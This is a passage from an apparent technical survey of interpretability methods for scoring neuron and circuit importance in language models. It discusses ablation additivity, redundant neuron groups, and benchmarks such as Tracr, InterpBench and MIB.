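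Yavuz didn't test those 18 neurons because the model was too large for the available hardware. Instead, he ran similar experiments on smaller models with groups of 12 neurons, testing all 4,096 subsets of each group. Each group consisted of the six neurons with the largest measured effects and the next six ranked by gradient estimate, so that neurons with weak individual effects could still be included. He changed activations only at the last token of the prompt. He measured the margin, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of one particular wrong answer.

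### Twelve neurons that seem to know capitals

In Yavuz's first study, Qwen3-0.6B answered ten questions about capital cities by choosing between two options, such as "A. Paris" and "B. Stockholm". Setting the 12 selected neurons to zero lowered the margin by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons barely changed it. The effects were almost perfectly additive. The sum of the single-neuron effects explained 99% of the variance in the effects of the subsets, and no pair of neurons had an interaction above the threshold. Zeroing the same 12 selected neurons lowered the margin by 24% on ten new questions.

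Replacing the 12 activations with their values from other capital questions changed the margin by at most 1%. The neurons output nearly the same numbers whatever the question. Their activations had a typical size of 2.53 and typically differed from their average on the other questions by only 0.12. Zeroing them therefore removed a constant that the rest of the model relies on, as in the earlier example of a neuron that always outputs 5, so the results above don't show that the group stores knowledge about capitals.

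The neurons may still carry information that all the questions share, such as the fact that the prompt offers two lettered options. Copying in activations from prompts with a different format would test this. But the experiment rules out, at least for these questions, that the group supplies the information about which city is right. The comparison with random neurons, the tests of additivity and the new questions couldn't have shown this.

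### Twelve neurons that change the answer

The second study used two-step questions, such as "Who killed the father of the main character of The Lion King?" A model can reach the answer, "Scar", by first working out that the main character is Simba. Yavuz wrote 20 such questions and kept those for which each model answered both the full question and its two separate steps correctly by a clear margin.

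For each question, he patched in activations from the prompt that asks only for the first step ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?"). He selected the 12 neurons whose patching reduced the margin most. An answer counts as flipped if the model then ranks the first-step answer (here, "Simba") above the correct one.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers flipped, 12 selected neurons | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
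| Answers flipped, 12 random neurons | 0 of 11 | 0 of 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Generated text starts with the first-step answer | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Smallest subset that flips the answer, median (range) | 4 (1–6) | 2 (1–8) | 2 (1–7) |
| Flipped questions where two subsets with no shared neuron each suffice | 3 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 7 of 8 |

A smaller subset of the full group was always enough to change the answer. For the Lion King question, the smallest sufficient subset had four neurons in Qwen3-1.7B, eight in Llama-3.2-1B and seven in Gemma-3-1B. On many other questions, two separate parts of the group could each change the answer alone. In those cases, the 12 listed neurons do change the answer, but a quite different list would too.

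Such alternatives don't necessarily mean that the neurons are redundant. Suppose that each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 0.5 and that the effects add up exactly. If the margin starts at 2, any five neurons flip the answer, so two groups of five with no neurons in common can each flip it. If the margin starts at 4, flipping the answer takes nine neurons, and any two groups of nine share at least six. The neurons are equally independent in both cases, and only the model's initial confidence differs.

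Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Separate sufficient subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a larger margin. He chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, and the low-margin questions may differ from the rest in other ways. He identified the separate subsets from the margin alone, without checking the text the model generates. In Qwen3-1.7B, he did check the generated text for four subsets that make the model answer "Simba", and all four contained the same two neurons.

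The effects in this study were less additive than in the first. On average, the combined effect of the patches was about a fifth smaller than the sum of their separate effects. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs had interactions above the threshold, but the threshold was high. Because rounding errors could reach 0.5 logits, Yavuz had to ignore interactions of up to 1.5 logits in the worst case. Interactions below the threshold can still add up across the 66 pairs in each group.

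It is also unclear how much of the effect comes from the specific content of the patch. Activations from an unrelated two-step question lowered the margin by a median of 85% to 92%, compared with 152% to 189% for activations from the matching first step. So about half of the effect may come from disrupting the right answer rather than from supplying "Simba". But the groups did depend on the subject. When Yavuz used a group selected for one question to patch another, with activations from that other question's first step, the margin fell by only 9% to 18%.

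Testing all 4,096 subsets of the 12 chosen neurons shows how they work together, but not whether the right 12 were chosen. Selecting neurons mostly by their individual effects could miss a redundant pair like h1 and h2.

### Groups of a hundred neurons in a reasoning model

Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, found that the effects of individual neurons were not at all additive. Pruning, which makes a model smaller by deleting parts of it, requires knowing which parts the model can do without. The study used DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model that writes out its reasoning before answering and has 250,880 MLP neurons. Mishra measured the model's loss on its own written reasoning about school maths problems, so a positive effect here means that ablation increased the loss.

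Ablating one neuron had a median effect of 0.000024 on the loss. A sham change the size of a rounding error altered the loss by about 0.0001, so most single-neuron effects were too small to measure. Mishra also computed the scores separately on two halves of the data and compared the rankings using rank correlation, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

| Neurons ablated together | Rank correlation between halves |
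|---|---|
| 1 | 0.059 |
| 3 | −0.366 |
| 30 | 0.367 |
| 100 | 0.781 |

Mishra then compared the effect of each of 50 groups of 100 neurons with the sum of its members' effects. All 50 sums were negative, which would mean that removing the neurons helps the model. But removing the whole group made the loss worse in 45 cases (90%), so the group's effect had the opposite sign to the sum. The group's effect was typically about a tenth the size of the sum.

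A group's effect can differ in sign from the sum of its neurons' separate effects only if the neurons interact or the measurements contain errors. Mishra attributes the difference to cancellation, but cancellation alone can't produce it, because effects that raise and lower the loss cancel in the sum just as they do in the group.

The sums could well be wrong, because each adds up 100 numbers that are mostly below the measurement floor. Independent random errors wouldn't explain why all 50 sums are negative, since they would make only about half of them negative. But a small error shared by all the measurements, such as a rounding difference between the normal run and the ablated ones, would be multiplied by 100 in each sum. Mishra ran the models in bfloat16, a 16-bit format in which values near 20 can only change in steps of 0.125. Yavuz started his first study in the same format and switched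 to 32 bits because the logits were too coarse for single-neuron effects. Repeating Mishra's comparison in 32 bits would show how much of the disagreement is real.

Some single-neuron scores can be useful despite the low correlation between halves. Mishra ranked neurons by gradient estimates, whose rank correlation with real ablations was 0.65, too low to pass a validation check. Ablating the top 1% of this ranking still raised the loss by 0.70, while ablating random groups raised it by at most 0.085. Most neurons have almost no effect, so their order is mostly noise, and they dominate a correlation that counts every neuron equally, but the few neurons with large effects can rank near the top. In Gemma-2-9B, Zhang and colleagues found that gradient estimates were within about 1.5% of measured effects on simpler tasks, which would be impossible if the measurements were noise.

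Mishra recommends scoring whole attention heads or groups of at least 100 neurons. This is sensible for pruning, where the ranking of the least important neurons determines which to delete. It doesn't help explain a behaviour, because a group's score can't show which of its neurons cause that behaviour.

### Why one study finds additivity and the other doesn't

Yavuz and Mishra studied different neurons, tasks and outputs, and several of the differences favour additivity in Yavuz's experiments.

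Yavuz selected neurons that push the margin in the same direction, so their effects can't cancel much. These effects are also large enough to measure. A group not selected for large effects contains neurons that push in both directions, most of them very weakly.

The output measures also differ. Yavuz's margin is the difference between two logits at one token, and logits are close to a sum of contributions from the model's components. Mishra's loss depends on the logits of the whole vocabulary at every token of a long text. It is computed from probabilities, which don't change in proportion to the logits, so contributions that add up in the logits may not add up in the loss.

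Group size alone could explain the contrast, because the number of pairs grows much faster than the number of neurons. Suppose ablating any one neuron changes the loss by −1, in some small unit, and every pair has an interaction of +0.022.

| | 12 neurons | 100 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of single effects | −12 | −100 |
| Number of pairs | 66 | 4,950 |
| Sum of interactions | +1.5 | +108.9 |
| Effect of the group | −10.5 | +8.9 |

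The effects of these neurons nearly add up when a researcher tests 12 of them together. In a test of 100, the group's effect would have the opposite sign to the sum of the individual effects and about a tenth of its size, as Mishra found, even though no single interaction would be large enough to notice.

To find out which explanation is right, someone would need to test selected and random groups of both sizes in the same model, using both output measures. Neither study does this, so the two results don't yet contradict each other.

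### Neuron communities

A different approach is to let the model's behaviour on ordinary text suggest the groups. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, a study from Goodfire, did this for Llama 3.1 8B:

1. Run the model on ten million prompts. For each one, use a gradient estimate to find the five neurons in each layer that most affect the predicted next token.
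2. Link two neurons if they appear together on these lists much more often than their individual frequencies would predict.
3. Use a clustering algorithm to split the resulting graph into "communities" of up to 128 neurons.
4. Test each community on new prompts.

A community passes the test on a prompt if zeroing it changes the prediction a lot, while zeroing the other MLP neurons in the same layers changes it little. The researchers never zero a few neurons that are influential on more than 20% of prompts. They also check that zeroing all the MLP neurons in those layers except these few, including the community, changes the prediction a lot, since otherwise any group would pass as sufficient. They measure all changes as KL divergence from the intact model's prediction.

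One community has six neurons in six layers and makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". On randomly chosen prompts ending in "an", zeroing these six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Those six layers have 86,016 MLP neurons, and keeping only the six and four of the always-influential neurons gave a median of 0.053. Very few of these layers' MLP neurons are therefore needed on such prompts, although the attention heads and the other layers have to stay intact.

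Removing all of the layers except the four neurons did slightly less damage (median 3.15) than removing the six. Presumably the other neurons in these layers push the prediction in the wrong direction when the six are missing.

Shilov and colleagues then tested all 64 subsets of the six neurons on 100 prompts, keeping the other neurons in those layers at zero except for the always-influential ones. The table shows the average divergence for some of these subsets, with each neuron named by its layer.

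| Community neurons kept | Divergence |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06–0.07 |
| Only layers 5 and 14 | 0.07 |
| Only layers 5 and 12 | about 0.2 |
| All except layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| Only layer 14 | 0.68 |
| All except layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
| None | 4.56 |

The neuron in layer 14 is by far the strongest on its own, yet removing it from the full community makes almost no difference. Single ablations would rank all six neurons equally low, like h1 and h2 in the five-neuron network. Shilov and colleagues call this redundant voting, because the neurons contribute unequally to the same decision and can largely replace one another. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (Oskin, 2026) reports a similar result in a small language model whose hidden units compute explicit logical combinations. The model uses the features that the readable units track, but the individual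 units are redundant.

Another community, which has seven neurons, copies a name from earlier in the text, as when the model repeats the file name "Delta.exe". Removing a single neuron in layer 23 from this community raises the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. A single-neuron ranking would find this neuron. So the model has some groups that depend on one neuron and others in which no single neuron is necessary. A researcher can't tell which kind a group is without removing its neurons both separately and together.

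The clustering finds redundant neurons because they only need to appear repeatedly among the top five in their layer, not have large effects. It can still miss them if they are completely redundant. The slopes for h1 and h2 at x = 1 are exactly zero, so neither would make the list in step 1 if five other neurons in its layer had any effect.

Communities passed the tests on 10.3% of new prompts in at least one layer, and on 3.3% in at least twelve layers. Some of these passes are due to chance, because many communities and combinations of layers are tested on each prompt. In a smaller comparison, the real communities passed on 9.9% of prompts, and communities with shuffled neurons passed on 2.9%. Communities built from activation sizes, without gradients, did no better than the shuffled ones, passing on 2.5% to 2.7%. The method analyzes only the last token and may miss many groups, so these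 figures don't show that the other 90% of predictions depend on large numbers of neurons.

### Learning all the scores at once

The studies above score neurons first and test groups afterwards. Researchers can also learn the scores jointly, by searching for the smallest set of components that preserves the output when the rest are ablated. In earlier versions of this idea, each component gets a mask, a number between 0 (removed) and 1 (intact). An optimiser adjusts all the masks together to bring as many as possible to zero while keeping the output the same.

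In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) think that sets found this way are unlikely to be faithful to the model's mechanism, because the optimiser tests only one combination of removals. For example, if two components cancel each other, it can remove both without changing the output, even though removing either alone would change it. They require the output to stay the same when *any* combination of the unimportant components is removed, fully or partially. Under this rule, both cancelling components count as important.

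The table applies both rules to the five-neuron network at x = 1, choosing the fewest important neurons each time.

| Neuron | Zeroed alone | Shapley value | Important if one joint removal must work | Important if every removal must work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 0 | 0.5 | Yes | Yes |
| h2 | 0 | 0.5 | No | No |
| h3 | 5 | 5 | No | Yes |
| h4 | −5 | −5 | No | Yes |
| h5 | 0 | 0 | No | No |

Both rules require only one of h1 and h2, and it doesn't matter which. The less strict rule leaves out h3 and h4, which gives the shortest account of how the network reproduces its input. That account would mislead anyone who planned to edit h3, because it lists h3 as removable. The stricter rule avoids this problem by including h3 and h4, but its list doesn't show that the two neurons have no combined effect.

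Bushnaq and colleagues apply the rule to pieces of weight matrices instead of neurons. They write each matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which detects one pattern in the incoming activations and writes one pattern to the output. A second neural network looks at the activations and gives each piece an importance g between 0 and 1 at every token. During training, the strength of the piece is set to

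m = g + (1 − g) · r

where r is any number from 0 to 1. A piece with an importance of 1 always stays at full strength, while one with an importance of 0 can have any strength. Training changes the pieces and their importances together, so that the model's predictions stay the same while the importances are as small as possible. Testing every combination of values for r is impossible. The researchers therefore choose some at random and others by an adversarial search for the combination that does the most damage.

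They applied this to a small language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. It produced about 10,000 pieces that were ever in use, and on average 205 of them were important at any one token. When they gave the unimportant pieces random strengths, the model's loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, the loss the original model had reached after 27% of its training.

The adversarial tests went less well, because longer searches found combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces that matter a great deal. The divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 search steps, 3.8 after 80 and 25 after 160. These results are far from the ideal in which every combination of these pieces is harmless, though Bushnaq and colleagues don't consider complete robustness desirable.

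The importances also don't rank neurons, because one piece of a weight matrix can involve many neurons. The same rule would work with neurons as the components, but the optimiser couldn't reshape them to make the groups smaller.

### Relations among several neurons

Unlike these scores, *The Tangled Web They Weave* directly represents which neurons act together on which others. Its method can link a group of neurons to a target, as well as linking one neuron to another as an ordinary graph does. The number of possible links between groups grows as 3 to the power N for N neurons, so the method builds larger groups from smaller ones and adds a neuron to a group only if all the smaller links already exist.

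The method tests a link by changing the network's input so that the group's activations gradually fall, then checking whether the target's activation changes by more than a set amount. Changing the input instead of overwriting neurons avoids combinations of activations that no input could produce, but it means a link shows only that neurons change together as the input changes, not that one influences the other. In the five-neuron network, the only way to lower h1 is to lower the input x, which also lowers the other four neurons. The method would therefore link h1 to h5 even though neither influences the other. In the published examples, some links even run from a later layer back to an earlier one.

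The experiments used networks with seven or eight hidden neurons that sort points on a plane into four quadrants. In two networks with weights set by hand, the links matched the intended computation, and none joined more than three neurons. The trained networks had many more links (up to 365, counting single neurons and counting each ordering of a group separately), and some joined five neurons. But untrained networks with random weights gave structures of similar size. For one of the two designs, 5 of the 12 untrained structures were larger than the trained network's structure for the same quadrant.

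## Tests in systems whose mechanism is already known

Researchers can measure the effect of removing a group of neurons from an ordinary model, but they can't check whether a ranking of neurons is correct, because nobody has an independent account of how the model works. Instead, they usually compare the ranking with a circuit that other researchers found by hand. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) checked the accepted circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. They replaced each component's output with its output on another prompt and counted wrong answers. Replacing components in the circuit caused errors 2.8% of the time on average, compared with 0.9% for the others, but some components outside the circuit had larger effects than some inside it.

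Those averages leave out the first layer's MLP block, which caused errors 99.9% of the time. The researchers who found the circuit hadn't studied this block, so it isn't on their list. Scoring against that list would therefore penalize a method for correctly ranking the block first.

The alternative is to choose a mechanism first and build a network around it, so that the mechanism provides an answer key.

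### Transformers compiled from programs

*Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that turns a short program, written in a language called RASP, into the weights of a transformer. RASP has two kinds of instruction. One kind changes the value at each token position separately, and Tracr converts it into an MLP block. The other averages values from selected positions, and Tracr converts it into an attention head.

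One program computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. In the compiled transformer, an MLP block writes 1 to one coordinate of the residual stream if the token is "x" and 0 if it isn't. An attention head then averages that coordinate over the positions so far and writes the result to another coordinate. The transformer's other attention layer and MLP block do nothing, so a discovery method should select only the working block and head.

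Unlike trained transformers, compiled ones have mostly zero weights and give each variable its own coordinates in the residual stream. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a matrix that compresses the stream into fewer coordinates. The program that counts "x" still worked when they cut its stream from 14 coordinates to 6.

A program that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate after compression, but its mechanism changed. The compiled version has a separate coordinate for each position a number can move to, while the compressed version seemed to store the position as a single number. The compressed version's layer outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 with the originals, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. The original program therefore no longer exactly described the model's mechanism, even though training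 had changed only the compression matrix.

### Training a known circuit into a network

Gupta and colleagues start with a circuit and train an ordinary-looking transformer to contain it. Training has three requirements:

1. The transformer gives the correct output on normal inputs.
2. If a component in the circuit receives its value from another input, the transformer's output changes as the known mechanism predicts.
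3. If a component outside the circuit receives its value from another input, the output stays the same.

Earlier training methods imposed only the first two requirements, so a network could satisfy them while doing part of the computation outside the intended circuit. The third requirement is meant to prevent this. InterpBench contains 86 such transformers: one performs a simplified version of indirect object identification, and the other 85 are based on Tracr programs.

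The resulting networks are more realistic than compiled transformers. In one comparison, the KL divergence between their weights and those of a normally trained network was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for transformers compiled with Tracr.

Gupta and colleagues compare discovery methods by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen edge from the circuit ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside it, with ties counted as half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and guessing scores about 0.5, as in the earlier tests of ACDC.

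AUROC can also score rankings of neurons. In the five-neuron network, if the key contains only h1 and h2, which carry the answer, the single-neuron ranking scores 0.17, far worse than guessing, because it puts them below h3 and h4 and level with h5. If the key contains all four neurons that influence the output, the same ranking scores 0.75. So even when the mechanism is completely known, someone has to decide what belongs in the key. AUROC also doesn't depend on the order of the key's members relative to each other, so a perfect score doesn't mean that the most influential edge comes first.

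Gupta and colleagues tested five methods on 16 of the transformers. ACDC, which deletes edges one at a time by intervention, did best, although its lead over EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with averaged slopes) wasn't statistically significant. A randomly chosen ACDC score had a 91% chance of beating one from plain edge attribution patching, and a 74% chance of beating one from a method that learns which components to keep. Against a version that learns which edges to keep, the chance was 54%, a very small difference that Gupta and colleagues still report as significant.

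Plain edge attribution patching may have done badly because of how these models were trained. Their gradients were very small, possibly because training continued until the transformers met all three requirements perfectly on the validation data. The result may therefore not apply to ordinary models.

Whether an answer key appears correct also depends on the kind of intervention. Replacing the value of a component outside the circuit with its value on another input almost never changes the output, but zeroing the component can. In a transformer that compares how many opening and closing tokens have appeared, zeroing the median component outside the circuit changed the output 75% of the time. Gupta and colleagues accept that their circuits may not be entirely correct, but point out that researchers widely consider zeroing unreliable.

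A known circuit can even fail a test of circuit faithfulness. When Gupta and colleagues replaced everything outside the known circuits with average values, accuracy fell below 75% in 5 of the 16 transformers. The transformer that computes the fraction of "x" tokens got no answers within 0.05 of the correct value, but 84% within 0.25. Training had changed components outside the circuit one at a time, which doesn't guarantee that the output stays correct when all of them change together.

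### The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark

In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) combined one test in which the correct circuit is known with eleven in which it isn't. For the test with the known circuit, they used the InterpBench procedure to train a six-layer transformer to contain a simplified indirect-object circuit, and they scored the test with AUROC.

The other eleven each pair a task with an ordinary language model and measure circuit faithfulness. The models are GPT-2 Small, Qwen-2.5 0.5B, Gemma-2 2B and Llama-3.1 8B. The tasks are indirect object identification, two-digit addition and subtraction, multiple-choice questions that state the colour of an object, and easy and hard school science questions. Each prompt comes with a counterfactual prompt, such as the same question with the answers in a different order. To test a circuit, the researchers replace the values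 of every component outside it with those from the counterfactual prompt.

They measure m, the logit of the correct answer minus the logit of the counterfactual prompt's answer, and calculate

f = [m(circuit) − m(no components)] / [m(whole model) − m(no components)]

An f of 0 means that the circuit preserves none of the model's preference for the correct answer, and an f of 1 means that it preserves all of it. Mueller and colleagues calculate f for circuits containing from 0.1% to 100% of the edges and summarise the results with two scores. The circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the average of f over all sizes, and higher is better. The circuit-model distance (CMD) is the average distance between f and 1, and lower is better.

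For example, if f is 1.4 over half the range of circuit sizes and 0.6 over the other half, CPR is 1.0 and CMD is 0.4. Leaving out components that work against the correct answer can raise a circuit's CPR. CMD penalises this, so it is the better measure of whether a circuit explains everything the model does.

Neither average depends much on the results for circuits small enough for a person to read, because sizes below 1% make up only 1% of the range. The calculation interpolates linearly between the results at 50% and 100% of the edges, so a method whose circuits preserve nothing until they include the whole model would still score about 0.25 on CPR and 0.75 on CMD, almost exactly what random rankings scored.

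The table gives AUROC for the known circuit and CMD for two of the other tests. In the method names, "neurons" means the coordinates of a component's output vector.

| Method | Known circuit, AUROC (higher is better) | GPT-2, indirect objects, CMD (lower is better) | Qwen-2.5, indirect objects, CMD (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG, blending activations | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Edge attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
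| Edge attribution patching, optimal constants | 0.77 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Learned edge masks | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Edge attribution patching, counterfactual values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| EAP-IG, blending inputs | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Information flow routes (no interventions) | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.69 |
| Attribution patching of neurons, averaged slopes | 0.62 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
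| Attribution patching of neurons | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.33 |
| Exact patching of each edge | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that EAP-IG with blended inputs is the best method on average, but it tied for sixth out of ten methods on the known circuit. Exact patching had the best CMD, a measure of circuit faithfulness, on GPT-2 but the worst AUROC on the known circuit. A good faithfulness score is therefore not good evidence that a method finds the right edges.

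The AUROC column comes from a single small transformer, and even random scores had an AUROC of 0.44 instead of 0.5, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. But 0.28 for exact patching is surprisingly low for a method that measures real effects. Mueller and colleagues suggest this is partly because they ran it on fewer examples, since it is slow, and partly because it tests each edge separately, which may not predict what happens when several edges change. Too few examples would normally push the score towards 0.5. A systematic problem could push it as low as 0.28, as cancellation and redundancy do in the five-neuron network, but the benchmark results don't show the cause.

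The choice of replacement value also affects the comparison. On GPT-2, edge attribution patching got a much better CMD with counterfactual values than with averages, but the test also uses counterfactual values. On the known circuit, averages did slightly better.

The low scores for neurons don't apply directly to an MLP block's hidden neurons. Arora and colleagues got much shorter lists with hidden neurons than with output coordinates. MIB also counts each coordinate as a share of all its component's outgoing edges, including edges the task doesn't need. This makes circuits of coordinates large, and Mueller and colleagues consider that a likely reason for the circuits' poor results.

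### Later entries

*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes eight new methods for finding circuits that teams submitted to a competition based on MIB. One team averaged the scores from several existing methods. Its best combination reached a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2's indirect-object task, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. Another team recalculated EAP-IG scores on resampled data and discarded edges whose effects kept changing sign. This method had some of the best CMD scores, including 0.01 on the same task in Qwen-2.5, but on multiple-choice questions in Llama-3.1 it scored 0.45, much worse than the 0.14 of EAP-IG with blended inputs.

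A third team scored whole paths from input to output instead of single edges. On the same task, the method's CMD was 0.02 for GPT-2 and 0.57 for Qwen-2.5. The smallest differences from older methods are hard to interpret, because the older CMD scores match those from MIB's public test set, while the new entries were scored on a private one. Arad and colleagues report no known-circuit score for any of the new methods, so the reported gains are only in circuit faithfulness.

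MIB's second track tests whether part of a model behaves like a variable in a proposed algorithm, such as the carried 1 in addition. For Gemma-2 2B, results on the carried 1 were no better than chance. Because the model's actual method of addition is unknown, it is impossible to tell whether the methods missed the variable or the model adds in some other way. Across this track, sparse autoencoder features generally did no better than ordinary coordinates.

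### When several explanations fit

A network can also have more than one correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks to compute Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all true or false. The networks were small enough for the researchers to list and test every candidate explanation. They tried starting from a circuit and looking for an interpretation of it, and also starting from an algorithm and looking for the part of the network that implements it.

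Neither approach gave a unique answer. Different circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit could be interpreted in several ways. Different algorithms also passed the same causal tests, and one algorithm could match several parts of a network.

The five-neuron network has the same problem. Twelve of its 31 possible groups of neurons reproduce the output on both inputs when the other neurons are zeroed. Each of these groups contains h1, h2 or both, and either both or neither of h3 and h4, with or without h5. No neuron belongs to all 12 groups, and choosing the smallest group doesn't give a unique answer, because h1 alone and h2 alone both work.

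There may therefore be no single set of "most important neurons." A researcher can still say that a group is sufficient, or that it is one of the smallest sufficient groups, but calling it *the* explanation requires checking for alternatives. In ordinary models, researchers can do this only within a small group chosen in advance, as when Yavuz found separate subsets that could each change an answer.

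One reply is that an explanation doesn't have to be unique to be useful. How much non-uniqueness matters depends on what people will do with the explanation. Someone who wants a smaller network that copies its input can keep either h1 or h2. But removing the behaviour requires disabling both, so if the explanation named only h1, a person who relied on it would disable h1 alone and the network would still copy its input.

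Additional tests can narrow the choice. Only 4 of the 12 sufficient groups are also necessary, and the smallest consists of h1 and h2. Méloux and colleagues also discuss a framework that requires explanations to pass several complementary tests.

### Lesions in a microprocessor

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested neuroscience methods on a system that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 chip used in early home computers and game consoles. They simulated the chip running three video games, then removed one transistor at a time and checked whether each game still started.

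Some transistors were necessary for only one of the three games. Transistors carry out basic operations that any program can use, so one can matter to a single game simply because the other two don't depend on the same operation. Testing more programs would probably reveal others that need it. The measurements were correct, but a neuroscientist who interpreted them like data from a brain might wrongly conclude that these were, for example, "Donkey Kong" transistors.

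Jonas and Kording also applied Granger causality to the combined activity of different regions of the chip. The method detected some real influences between regions and missed others. They could tell which results were right only because they already knew the chip's design.

The comparison with neural networks is imperfect because a microprocessor is general-purpose hardware and the rules of each game are in separate software, whereas training puts what a neural network learns about a task directly into its weights. A neuron that specialises in one task is therefore much more plausible than a transistor that specialises in one game. The six neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose a word starting with a vowel after "an" may be an example. But many tasks can share a neuron, just as many programs share a transistor, and testing only a few tasks can make a shared part look specialised.

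### Cleaner than ordinary models

Lindner and colleagues describe tests on compiled transformers as a "minimum bar" for a method, not a full validation. Gupta and colleagues go further and argue that a method that can't find the right circuit in InterpBench won't give faithful results in large models. This claim may be too strong, because a method can also fail in InterpBench for reasons specific to the benchmark's transformers, such as their unusually small gradients.

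Success in these tests is even harder to generalise. Each InterpBench transformer performs one task, and the one for indirect objects has a residual stream of only 64 numbers. In an ordinary model, the same components support many tasks, and those outside a circuit often influence the output too. Tracr's transformers also have no normalisation, so they lack the self-repair it causes in ordinary models.

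Training a clean circuit can remove the problems that methods most need to be tested on. For 69 of the InterpBench transformers, Gupta and colleagues changed many components outside the circuit at once during training, to make them less likely to act as backups. This makes the answer key more reliable but the transformers less useful for checking whether a method can handle redundancy.

The InterpBench answer keys cover attention heads and whole MLP blocks, so they can't be used to score a ranking of individual neurons. Tracr could provide an answer key for neurons, because the role of every weight is known. A researcher could compile a program, add a copy of one neuron and a pair of neurons that cancel each other, and check how each method ranks these neurons.

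## Tests on new inputs, other tasks and repeated samples

An ordinary language model has no answer key, but a researcher can still check whether a ranking made on one set of prompts predicts anything beyond those prompts. Four tests do this:

| Test | Procedure | What a good result supports |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | Ablate the top neurons on prompts that played no part in the ranking | The same ablation will do similar damage on similar prompts |
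| Matched random neurons | Ablate the same number of randomly chosen neurons | The damage depends on which neurons are missing, not just how many |
| Unrelated tasks | Ablate the top neurons while the model does something else | The neurons matter more for this task than for others |
| Repeated ranking | Rank the neurons again on fresh prompts | The list doesn't depend on the particular prompts |

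In the five-neuron network, h3 ties for first place and passes every test that applies to it. The test on an unrelated task doesn't apply, because the network has only one task. Zeroing h3 moves the output by 5 whenever the input is 1, while zeroing one of the other neurons at random moves it by 1.25 on average. Repeating the ranking puts h3 in the same place. Yet h3 doesn't help the network copy its input, because h4 cancels its effect.

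So these tests can justify a prediction of damage without justifying a claim about how the neurons produce the answer. A claim about function, such as that certain neurons serve addition in particular, requires at least the test on unrelated tasks.

### Ablating the top neurons on new prompts

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied five models: Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each with and without instruction tuning, and Qwen3 4B. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean expressions, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about the colour of an object, and easy and hard school science questions. For each model and task, they did the following:

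1. Score every MLP neuron on each of 1,000 prompts, using either EAP-IG or relevance patching.
2. For each prompt, list the 10% of neurons with the highest scores.
3. Keep the neurons that appear on at least half of the 1,000 lists. These are the task's circuit.
4. Set the circuit to zero and measure accuracy on 200 other prompts.
5. Do the same with equally many random neurons from outside the circuit.

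They define a circuit's necessity as

(accuracy without the random neurons − accuracy without the circuit) / accuracy of the intact model

For instance, if the intact model gets 80% right, and this falls to 76% without the random neurons and 36% without the circuit, the necessity is 0.5. The measured necessity of neuron circuits, averaged over models and tasks, was 0.45 to 0.50, depending on the scoring method and on whether activations were replaced with zeros or averages.

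Ablating neurons identified on one set of prompts can therefore seriously damage performance on another set of the same kind. But the average includes two tasks on which the ablation did little. On Boolean logic, some models scored barely above chance, so they had little accuracy to lose. On the indirect-object task, all five models had perfect accuracy before the ablation, and removing the circuit had little effect.

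Another experiment, with sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B, suggests why. Li and Subramani zeroed the 256 features that appeared on at least half of the indirect-object lists, and accuracy stayed at 100%. Zeroing each prompt's own top 10% of features instead lowered the log-probability of the correct name by 12 to 20, which divides its probability by at least 160,000. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from prompt to prompt. The comparison isn't quite even, because each prompt's own list has at least 1,000 features, compared with 256 shared ones. Still, keeping only the components that recur across prompts is likely to discard those that determine the part of the answer that changes.

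### One feature at a time

Random controls are just as useful for testing single units. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) chose features that stand for one word and its variants, so it was clear which output each feature should affect. They subtracted each feature's contribution from the residual stream wherever the feature was active and recorded the change in its word's logit. They compared these changes with the changes from removing random features of similar activation size. They did this at nearly every layer for seven pairings of a language model with an autoencoder family. In 178 of the 208 layers tested, removing single-word features lowered the word's logit significantly more than removing the controls.

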